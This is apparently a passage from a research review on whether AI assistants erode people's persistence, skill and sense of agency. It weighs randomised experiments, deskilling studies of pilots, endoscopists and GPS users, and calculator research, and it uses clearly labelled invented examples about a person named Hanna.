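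In the two trials of existing businesses, results were also better for those already doing well. In Kenya the harm was to owners with lower revenue and profits, and among the startups the top tenth gained the most. The Chinese evidence is more encouraging about newcomers with little capital, though the growth was concentrated near existing AI expertise. About 90 percent of the Kenyan owners had at least started college, so the trial provides little evidence about people with less schooling. Otis and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or previous use of ChatGPT.

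| Study | Randomised? | More output? | More attempts? | More self-chosen goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues, Kenya | Yes | Not on average | No detectable rise in innovation | Not measured |
| *Mapping AI into Production* | Yes, but both groups had AI | Yes | More tasks and more uses of AI | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues, Product Hunt | No | More products | Yes, but many were one-off | Likely, but not measured |
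| Cai and colleagues, China | No | Not measured | More small firms | Founders' reasons unknown |
| Ranganathan and Ye, one company | No | Yes, by workers' accounts | Yes, including work outside their training | Partly, until others expected it |
| ActivTrak, 467 companies | No | Longer days, which may not mean more output | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these studies tracks ambition itself. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) similarly criticizes the research as scattered, with each study examining an isolated outcome such as efficiency or the quality of ideas. LinkedIn's question about starting a business comes closest, but it covers only one kind of goal, and people who say they might start a business often don't.

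To study this better, researchers could ask several thousand adults to name a project they had given up on and say why, then offer a random half an AI assistant and help using it. Over the next five years, they would record who returned to the project, who replaced it with something larger or smaller, and who stopped again. They would need to track people who quit as carefully as those who finished, because counts of launches or new firms leave out anyone who never got that far.

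## Persistence and skill after AI help is taken away

The Kenyan owners and the startup founders still had AI when researchers measured their results, so neither trial shows what they could do without it. Liu and colleagues took the AI away in three experiments with 1,222 people. They also counted how often people gave up, which few others have measured.

### Three problems without the assistant

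In the first two experiments, people recruited online solved fraction problems that began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and progressed to problems with three steps. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Everyone could skip problems and was paid the same few dollars regardless of performance, and the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty. The AI group knew that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not that it would be removed before the last three.

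Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treated each skip as a decision not to try. They also counted skipped problems as unsolved, which mixes giving up with getting the answer wrong. To separate the two, the last column of the table shows the problems people solved as a share of those they attempted.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / no AI) |
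|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

Experiment 1 has the largest gap, but it excluded 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. Suppose the same share of the AI group should have been excluded, but most of those people stayed in with the assistant's help. If they could solve one in five of the final problems alone (a guess), and everyone else did as well as the comparison group, the AI group would average about 61 percent even if AI had done no harm. It actually averaged 57 percent.

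Experiment 2 screened everyone with a short pretest before any AI help, and its exclusion rates were almost equal, at about 12 and 13 percent. Its gap of 6 points amounts to one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping could have been chance, since the results are compatible with anything from about 2 points less skipping in the AI group to about 6 points more.

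Experiment 3 used reading questions like those on American college entrance tests. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The AI group skipped more questions, but the totals were small, at about 20 against two or three in the comparison group. When the researchers left out the AI group's two lowest scorers, its skip rate fell from 8 to 6 percent, which was still significantly higher than the comparison group's. A rough weighted average of Experiments 2 and 3 suggests that losing AI raised the share of problems people skipped by about 4 percentage points.

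### The people who wanted answers

After Experiment 2, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Another 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarification. They solved 76 percent of the final problems and skipped 5 percent, much like the comparison group. The remaining 12 percent said they had not used the assistant.

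But people chose how to use the assistant, and their choices probably reflected differences that already existed between them. The 37 people who ignored it solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group. Hardly anyone in either group had used AI, so AI can't have caused that difference. Some of it may be luck, since the group was so small, but these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start. If so, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

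Liu and colleagues note that all these groups did about equally well on the pretest. But the pretest had only three one-step problems, so it isn't much of a test of who is willing to work through a harder one. To find out whether hints are safer than answers, researchers would have to assign them to people at random.

### Giving up, or missing practice?

Even the randomized comparison between people with and without AI doesn't show why the AI group did worse. The simplest explanation is lost practice. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem. In Experiment 2, the comparison group did as well on the final problems as on the easier pretest, so practice probably helped.

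If this is right, AI did not take away a skill people already had. It cost them an improvement they would otherwise have made.

Lost practice could explain the skipping too. Liu and colleagues describe skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, but someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip a problem that requires it. They could test this by ending the experiment with a different kind of puzzle that nobody had practised. If the AI group still gave up sooner, a lack of fraction practice could not be the reason.

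Some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. *Skinner's AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that Liu and colleagues tested an "answer-vending machine" rather than AI in general, and that they gave it to people for ten minutes and then took it away. Experiment 2 partly controlled for annoyance by giving the comparison group a panel of worked examples that also disappeared. But losing three examples you have already read is much less annoying than losing an assistant that can give you every answer. Annoyance should also fade, and three problems are too few to show whether it did.

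The groups also received different instructions in Experiment 2, where only the comparison group was encouraged to use pen and paper and take their time. Someone who had spent ten minutes copying the AI's answers may have had no paper at hand when the AI was taken away.

Both groups received fixed pay, so it can't explain the gap by itself. But it may have widened the gap, because people who earn $3.40 either way lose no money by skipping. A student in an exam, or Hanna with the rent due on her studio, has more reason to keep going.

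No full independent replication seems to have appeared yet. *Persistence Study Results* describes a community project that reuses the fraction problems and reports skips separately from wrong answers. It also gives some people a short exercise about learning from mistakes and offers everyone optional bonus problems to see who keeps going. These are good additions, but its author calls the project "a demonstration, not a serious replication" and asks readers not to treat its results as evidence for or against the original.

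The original study passed peer review, and the researchers presented it at a conference in October 2026. In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, Grace Liu said she worries about the loss of "desirable difficulties", the struggle that makes practice harder but builds skill over time. Her concern applies whether people skipped because they were discouraged or because they had missed the practice, but the broader claim that AI makes people less persistent depends on which reason is right.

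### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect on unaided performance. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half could use AI, including a ChatGPT account already open on their computer. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later they returned for a longer test and a second essay, both unannounced and without help.

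The AI group answered about 63 percent of the questions correctly on the first test, compared with 56 percent for the others, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (SD). A week later, the scores were 54 percent and 50 percent, a difference of 0.21 SD. That second difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, as was the AI group's 0.24 SD advantage in the quality of unaided essays. About a third of the AI group never used the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

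Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and looking things up. AI seems to have moved their effort from producing the essay to understanding the topic. They also enjoyed the work more.

The gains are small in absolute terms, at around a third of a question on the first test and slightly more on the second. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they left out everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, which makes that result more trustworthy, though it is less precise.

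Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other trials and also found that access to AI while studying raised unaided scores, by 0.19 SD on average (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29). But many of those trials tested specially designed AI tutors, and some compared AI with another kind of teaching.

Contractor and Reyes also report that students who used AI as a tutor kept more of their gains than those who had it write for them. They did not randomly assign students to these groups. A research assistant sorted them afterwards by reading their chat logs. Only 9 percent of the AI users, about six people, had mainly let it do the work. Their essays were far better than the comparison group's while they had AI, and no better a week later. That would be expected if the AI had written the earlier essays, but six people are too few to show how much delegation harms learning.

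The sorting of users also changed between versions of the paper. In the July 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes put 32 percent of users in the group that let AI do the work and 49 percent in the group that worked with it. By October they had added a mixed category, with 27 percent of users, and raised the share who worked with AI to 61 percent. Their estimate of the gain a week later fell from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points. The main conclusion survived, but the split depends heavily on how the researchers defined the groups.

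This trial is good evidence against the claim that ordinary chatbots always leave people less able. It gives much less evidence about persistence, because no student had a skip button and nobody measured how long students would keep working on a difficult task after losing access to AI.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Adults often have to learn something new at work while getting the job done. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 experienced programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that helps a program run several tasks at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two small projects with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. All could search the web.

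Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the comparison group. The difference was 0.74 SD, the largest loss in any of the main experiments here. (The paper also reports a raw difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group was not significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both projects and four people in the comparison group ran out of time.

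The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and many of those errors forced them to understand how Trio works. This fits the idea that people learn from getting stuck and finding a way out. It also fits comments from a few people in the AI group, who said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention.

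Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and described six ways of using the assistant. The seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while the four who handed over all the coding averaged 39 percent. The best score, 86 percent, came from only two people, who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. Because the programmers chose their own approach, the contrast is descriptive, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how competitive programmers practise, rightly notes.

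The trial's conditions encouraged people to delegate. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat $150, and the programmers wouldn't need Trio for a job the following week. A real employee might take more care, or might face the same pressure to work fast from a manager.

Their pilot studies also revealed a problem that could affect much of this research. On one recruitment website, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 percent still did. Shen and Tamkin moved to another website and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help but did not watch their screens. Cheating could have made Liu and colleagues' measured effect too small if people in the comparison group used AI during practice, or too large if they used it on the final problems.

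### Days and months later

All these losses appeared within about an hour of people using AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) retested 55 students in C programming after 48 hours. Those who had worked without AI scored higher on a quiz both times, so the AI group's disadvantage was still present after two days. At the retest, 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of the others. However, people naturally forget code they didn't write, and the students without AI had worked nearly twice as long on one task.

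Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites a trial by André Barcaui that found a similar result after a longer delay. In it, 120 undergraduates studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had been allowed to use the chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. This is the longest follow-up among these trials, and it contradicts the idea that people quickly catch up. But the test measured only what students remembered, so it doesn't show whether they were still willing to try.

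Trials in which people use AI for months often compare one kind of AI help with another, as in a 12-week chess programme. Fan describes a semester-long trial that compared types of AI feedback among 329 students. Students who received specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only questions to reflect on. This helps with designing an assistant but doesn't show whether a semester with AI leaves people more or less capable than a semester without it.

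Larger datasets cover years but are worse at isolating the effect of AI. Fan cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that students spent less time on problems that AI could solve after ChatGPT's release. Their scores on later tests fell when the tests were supervised and rose when they weren't. A general decline in students' ability doesn't easily explain both results, though other things also changed in those years.

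Nobody has properly tested whether people recover after AI help is taken away. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after removing the assistant. A follow-up could easily give the same people 30 more problems without AI to see whether the gap closes, then bring them back the next day. If the AI group caught up after ten problems, an occasional day without the assistant might be enough to protect people. If they still skipped more problems than the other group a month later, on tasks they had never done with AI, the case that AI erodes agency would be much stronger.

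### Why the results disagree

The three main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What AI could take over | Time and pay | First unaided test | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Solving problems like those on the test | About 15 minutes; fixed pay | 0.20 SD lower | None |
| Contractor and Reyes | Writing an essay, when the test was on facts and concepts | Up to 35 minutes; prizes for good results | 0.28 SD higher | 0.21 SD higher after a week |
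| Shen and Tamkin | Writing code, when the test was on understanding and fixing it | Up to 35 minutes, with instructions to hurry; fixed pay | 0.74 SD lower | None |

The timing of the test can't explain the disagreement, because all three groups of researchers tested people straight away. It only limits how far the results generalise, since a loss measured within minutes may disappear within hours, and a gain that halves in a week may be gone by the end of term.

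A better explanation is which part of the work AI replaced. Someone who lets AI solve a fraction problem misses the practice that the test requires. Someone who lets AI draft part of an essay on gene editing can still read about the topic, and may understand it better after asking questions. The programmers fall in between, because they could ask about Trio's concepts, but those who let the assistant write the code ran into fewer errors and so got less practice fixing them.

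AI helps only if people use the time it saves to learn something. In Contractor and Reyes's model, AI makes reading and searching more productive, but letting it write an essay removes a reason to work. An example with invented numbers shows how one effect can outweigh the other. Hanna, who is 18, has an hour to learn how a game character finds its way around obstacles. Without AI, she spends 20 minutes reading and 40 minutes coding, and learns one idea every ten minutes, or six in total. With AI, the code takes ten minutes and teaches her nothing, but the assistant's explanations help her learn one and a half ideas in every ten minutes of reading.

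| What Hanna does (invented figures) | Minutes reading | Minutes on code | Ideas learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 20 | 40 | 6 |
| Uses AI, then reads for the rest of the hour | 50 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Uses AI, reads as long as before, then stops | 20 | 10 | 3 |

She has to read for 40 minutes to break even. Contractor and Reyes' students were in a laboratory with little else to do, so they resembled the Hanna who stays for the whole hour. Contractor and Reyes warn that people outside a laboratory will often use AI to save time, so they don't conclude that AI will raise learning overall. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI mainly harmed those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same as them. But the students chose their own pace, so the fast finishers may have cared less about the subject.

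But time on the task isn't enough. Shen and Tamkin's two groups worked for similar lengths of time, and the AI group still learned less. Some in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant, and the group as a whole spent much less time coding. The invented example also treats every idea as equal. Hanna might learn seven ideas from reading and still be unable to fix her game when the fox gets stuck behind a tree.

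Incentives could be part of the answer. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and better essays, so they had a reason to learn even when AI could write for them. People in the other two studies earned the same however much they learned. Because the tasks also differed, nobody can tell how much the prizes mattered. Liu and colleagues could test this by repeating their second experiment and paying a random half of the participants for each problem they solve alone.

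People's existing skills may also matter. *Contractor and Reyes* cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can compare the assistant's draft with hundreds she has written and notice a better way to phrase a claim, while a junior lawyer may not know which parts of the draft are good. But *Contractor and Reyes* also cite a trial in which less educated adults kept some of their gains after losing AI, so beginners can sometimes benefit too.

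In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Afterwards, working alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Here again, the people who asked may have been weaker at the start. The researchers used statistical models to separate initial ability from later improvement, but such models can adjust only for measured ability and can't establish how the same person would have done if the assistant had refused to help.

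## What earlier automation and digital tools did to skill and initiative

The longest follow-up in those trials was 45 days. Pilots, plant operators and drivers have relied on machines for years, so their experience is a guide to what long-term use of AI might do. The guide is rough because researchers rarely compared them with similar people who worked without the machines.

### The skill people need when the machine fails

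Engineers often automate an industrial plant because they think people are unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers still leave people the tasks nobody knows how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who has only watched for a year is out of practice, yet handling a failure requires unusual actions and therefore more skill than normal. She may turn a control too far, then overcorrect, and send the process swinging above and below its target. She then has trouble telling whether the readings show a fault in the plant or her own misjudgement.

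Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace the lost practice, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The supervisors of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, but later operators would never have had those skills. A programmer who learned the trade before AI resembles the first supervisors, while Hanna, who has had an assistant since she was eight, resembles the later operators.

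Not all of these operators became passive. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought workers valued skill partly because it gave them status and the knowledge that they could take over if necessary. She proposed that operators control the process manually for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice at work. Her paper is an argument based on earlier research and examples from industry, so it doesn't show how much skill people lose.

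### Pilots who lost track of the flight

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had practised flying by hand early in their training, but only two still practised with all the main aids off, even occasionally. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

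The pilots could still fly the plane. Using only the basic instruments, they strayed off course on one of 48 course assignments during the arrival phase. Their speed and altitude errors in that phase were not significantly more common than with the autopilot on.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the computer, they had to remember where they were on the chart and what came next, and only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Three went below the published minimum altitude. Four read out a lower altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. The pilots could still operate the old radio equipment, so forgotten procedures don't explain these mistakes. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

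The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for faulty instruments. When an altimeter began to give false readings, every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude. Five never checked the other altimeters.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they think about something else. But a distractible pilot might navigate badly even after a career without computers. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and the simulator's copilot, unlike a real one, was not allowed to offer advice. The experiment therefore can't measure how far their skills had declined.

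The contrast between flying and navigating is more convincing, because it matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite. After four months without flying, pilots in that experiment kept most of their skill at the controls but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. AI assistants mostly take over planning and keeping track, so the navigation result is more worrying for their users.

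### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it was introduced.

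In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to relying on the software became less motivated and less focused without it.

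The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might have contributed to the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

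Differences in age can't explain much of the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. A 6-point fall from age alone would require the share of older patients to shrink by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The association with AI also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Other differences between the patients are harder to rule out.

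Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found alone a few months earlier. Deskilling alone doesn't easily explain this. The doctors may have become so inattentive that the software only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. This smaller difference could also have been chance. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and their number per patient did not change.

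A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

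| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. They seemed to keep some of that gain afterwards, but it almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did a larger share of the later examinations. The experienced doctors hardly changed, though the data are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points.

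Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once people no longer have the software. The Polish doctors may also have missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian trial did not count.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked a Japanese centre for three years, during which doctors worked both with and without AI. Their unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start seemed to improve. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which may have hidden a small harm from AI.

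A higher detection rate doesn't always mean better care, either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in more patients without AI than with it. They suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the difference rests on only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They add that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to need AI to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way.

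### Drivers and their sense of direction

People have used satellite navigation for much longer than chatbots. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 young drivers in Montreal how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then had them find objects in virtual mazes. Heavier users noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of the maze. The correlations were weak, at about −0.2, so lifetime use accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people. Heavier users learned the mazes about as quickly as lighter users.

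Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used satellite navigation most since the first tests had declined more on some of them, including the map drawing. The correlations were much stronger this time, but with only 13 people, one or two unusual drivers can change a correlation a lot.

People with a poor sense of direction may use satellite navigation more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely, because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any worse. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. In one maze they had no detectable relation to performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on part of the test. Someone could therefore use satellite navigation because they are bad at finding their way, yet still think their sense of direction is fine.

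Topete, He and colleagues (2024) note in *How is GPS used?* that researchers have rarely asked people how they use GPS. Someone who checks the map before setting off gets more practice at navigating than someone who follows each instruction. Dahmani and Bohbot also did not measure whether drivers went to more places. With GPS, a person who would never have driven alone to an unfamiliar city may now do it without hesitation, so she could go more places and do more even if her mental map is poorer.

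### Who made the plane turn?

Automation can also change how much people feel in control. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people with no flying expertise steer a simulated aircraft away from other planes. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At each higher level, the computer took over one more of these tasks, in that order. Participants' ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre fell with each increase in automation.

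The researchers also used a less direct measure, how long the delay between an action and its result seemed, which tends to be shorter when people act voluntarily. The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed. Participants pressed the same button at three of the four levels, so to feel in control they needed to have decided what the button would do as well as press it. Hanna may feel much the same difference between approving an assistant's plan for her game and making the plan herself.

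But help can make people feel more in control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 people in two experiments used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, while the computer corrected part of their error without telling them. They felt more in control with this help than without it, and the feeling began to decline only when the computer corrected more than 90 percent of the error. They were moving the joystick throughout and could see themselves doing well, whereas Berberian and colleagues' participants could see the computer making their decisions. An assistant that improves Hanna's code as she types, without drawing attention to it, might therefore make her feel more in control even though she is contributing less.

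### Older adults and schoolchildren

Older people who use digital tools tend to do better on tests of memory and reasoning than those who don't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if relying on these tools weakened thinking in general. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 411,000 adults, with an average age of about 69. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58 percent lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be.

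Technology may not be the reason. People whose memory is failing often give up their devices, and healthier, richer and better-educated people are more likely to have them. The link remained when researchers adjusted for education and income, and it also appeared in studies that followed people for years. But dementia can develop slowly for a decade or more before a diagnosis, so early decline could still have led some people to avoid technology. These adults also grew up without digital devices and had to learn to use them late in life, which may itself be good mental exercise. Their results are a reason to doubt that digital tools do severe general damage, but they are weak evidence about children who have always had an AI assistant.

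Research on calculators is closer to Hanna's situation. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled 79 studies. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally maintained or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, and they thought better of their own mathematical ability. But in fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. In 2003, Aimee Ellington pooled 54 later studies and found that pupils improved most when they could use calculators in tests as well as in lessons. When tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators did no harm overall.

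Most pupils who used calculators still learned to add and divide by hand, so these studies support using calculators alongside practice but don't show what would happen if calculators replaced that practice.

### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Even if people lose every skill they hand over to machines, they may not need those skills. Few people today can light a fire without matches, and hardly anyone's life is more limited as a result.

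The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a deeper version of this argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Because he always carries the notebook and trusts it, they argued, it is part of his memory, just as brain cells are part of other people's. By similar reasoning, if Hanna's assistant is always with her and she can rely on it, its skill at accounting is partly hers. The comparison is imperfect because Otto wrote in the notebook himself and had once accepted what it contains, while Hanna has never checked most of what her assistant produces.

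Bainbridge's objection is that tools fail, and are more likely to fail in unusual situations. How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hanna's studio makes 1,000 routine decisions a year. She would get 100 wrong working alone, and the assistant gets 20 wrong. If she stays in practice, she catches half of its mistakes, leaving 10. If she doesn't, she catches a tenth, leaving 18. Either way she is far better off with the assistant, and staying in practice prevents eight mistakes a year. If that practice takes 80 hours a year, it is worthwhile only if an average mistake would set her back more than ten hours. Most mistakes on invoices wouldn't. For an airline pilot, a single mistake could kill hundreds of people, so the practice is clearly worth it.

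But this calculation treats skill as insurance, and people also value agency for itself. On one view, only some skills matter for directing one's own life. Hanna needs to know what she wants, recognise bad advice, and be able to change course or refuse help, none of which requires dividing fractions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) similarly describes disempowerment as distorted beliefs, value judgements that are not one's own, or actions that conflict with one's values, rather than as lost skills. On this view, the pilots' trouble with radio navigation is a safety problem but doesn't make them less free.

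The opposing view is that people cannot keep their judgement while handing over everything else. Hanna learns to recognise bad code by writing some and watching it fail. If she stops doing the detailed work, she may still choose between the assistant's proposals, but with no good basis. Bainbridge saw this problem in plants where a computer made decisions because human judgement was not good enough, yet operators had to approve them. People also need practice at sticking with hard things, which is difficult to get from approving proposals.

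The evidence is poor for a stronger form of this view, which treats the mind as a muscle that weakens whenever a machine does its work. Simons and colleagues (2016) found in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* that practising one mental task does little to improve performance on very different ones. If practice transfers so little, losing one skill probably does little harm to unrelated ones. Hanna could forget how to find her way around a city and still design games just as well.

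The more limited claim, that judgement about a subject needs practice in that subject, is more plausible. All the pilots could recognise a faulty instrument, but many did not make the checks that would have kept them at their assigned altitude. Even so, people may not need to do all the work themselves. If Casner and colleagues are right about wandering minds, pilots would keep much of their judgement by following the computer's work closely. Nobody has yet tested this idea by assigning some pilots to follow closely and others not to, and Casner and colleagues doubt that people can follow closely for long when a machine seldom fails.

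### Why AI is not just another calculator

A calculator does only the arithmetic in a problem. A pupil still has to decide what to calculate, enter it correctly and notice if the answer is absurd, so she practises judgement. An AI assistant can take over all of these steps, including the choice of problem. If it does, she is left with no skills to practise or fall back on.

AI's mistakes are also harder to notice than a calculator's. A calculator is almost always right if the pupil presses the correct keys, and a wrong key often gives an obviously wrong answer. An AI assistant can give a wrong answer that is fluent and plausible, and the pupil may need to know the subject to notice the error. As assistants improve, she will see fewer mistakes, so she will have less practice at spotting them and less reason to check.

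Unlike a calculator, an assistant can also influence what Hanna does with her life, for example by suggesting a career or talking her out of opening a studio. If she hands over those decisions as well, she gives up the skills that even people less worried about deskilling think she must keep. But an assistant can also teach her, which a calculator can't. It can explain its work, set her a problem and wait while she tries it, so she could use it to recover a skill she had lost.

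## Whether people who feel more capable with AI are more capable

Hanna would have to notice that she had lost a skill before she could recover it with an assistant's help. People mostly judge their abilities by how their work turns out, and work done with AI can turn out well even if the person couldn't have done it alone. But Hanna may also be right to feel capable. If she can build a game that she couldn't have built a year ago, she can act on more of her goals, at least while she has the assistant.

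In 2025, Beacock and colleagues, a team from Google and the research firm Gemic, interviewed chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore for about two hours each in their homes and offices. People most often said AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. The researchers sorted these reported gains into five kinds, shown here with the sort of evidence that would confirm each one.

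| Kind of gain | What one person described | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting tasks done | Liam fixed a door after ChatGPT identified a part from his photo | The door works |
| Thinking clearly | Lazar discussed philosophy with AI to structure his thoughts | He argues better without it |
| Handling emotions | Angela used AI to calm down enough to judge a situation | People close to her notice a change |
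| Dealing with people | Teddy compared personality profiles to prepare for interviews | He gets more offers than he would have |
| Dealing with institutions | Koh learned enough about autism services to question his son's clinicians | His son gets better care |

Only the first kind is easy to check, and people reported the last kind least often. Some pointed to concrete results. Charmaine, in Singapore, thought that using AI to write emails and prepare for meetings had earned her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues. Her pay did rise, but she can't know what she would have earned without AI. Rhonda, an American business owner, said AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80 percent, a claim no test could confirm or refute.

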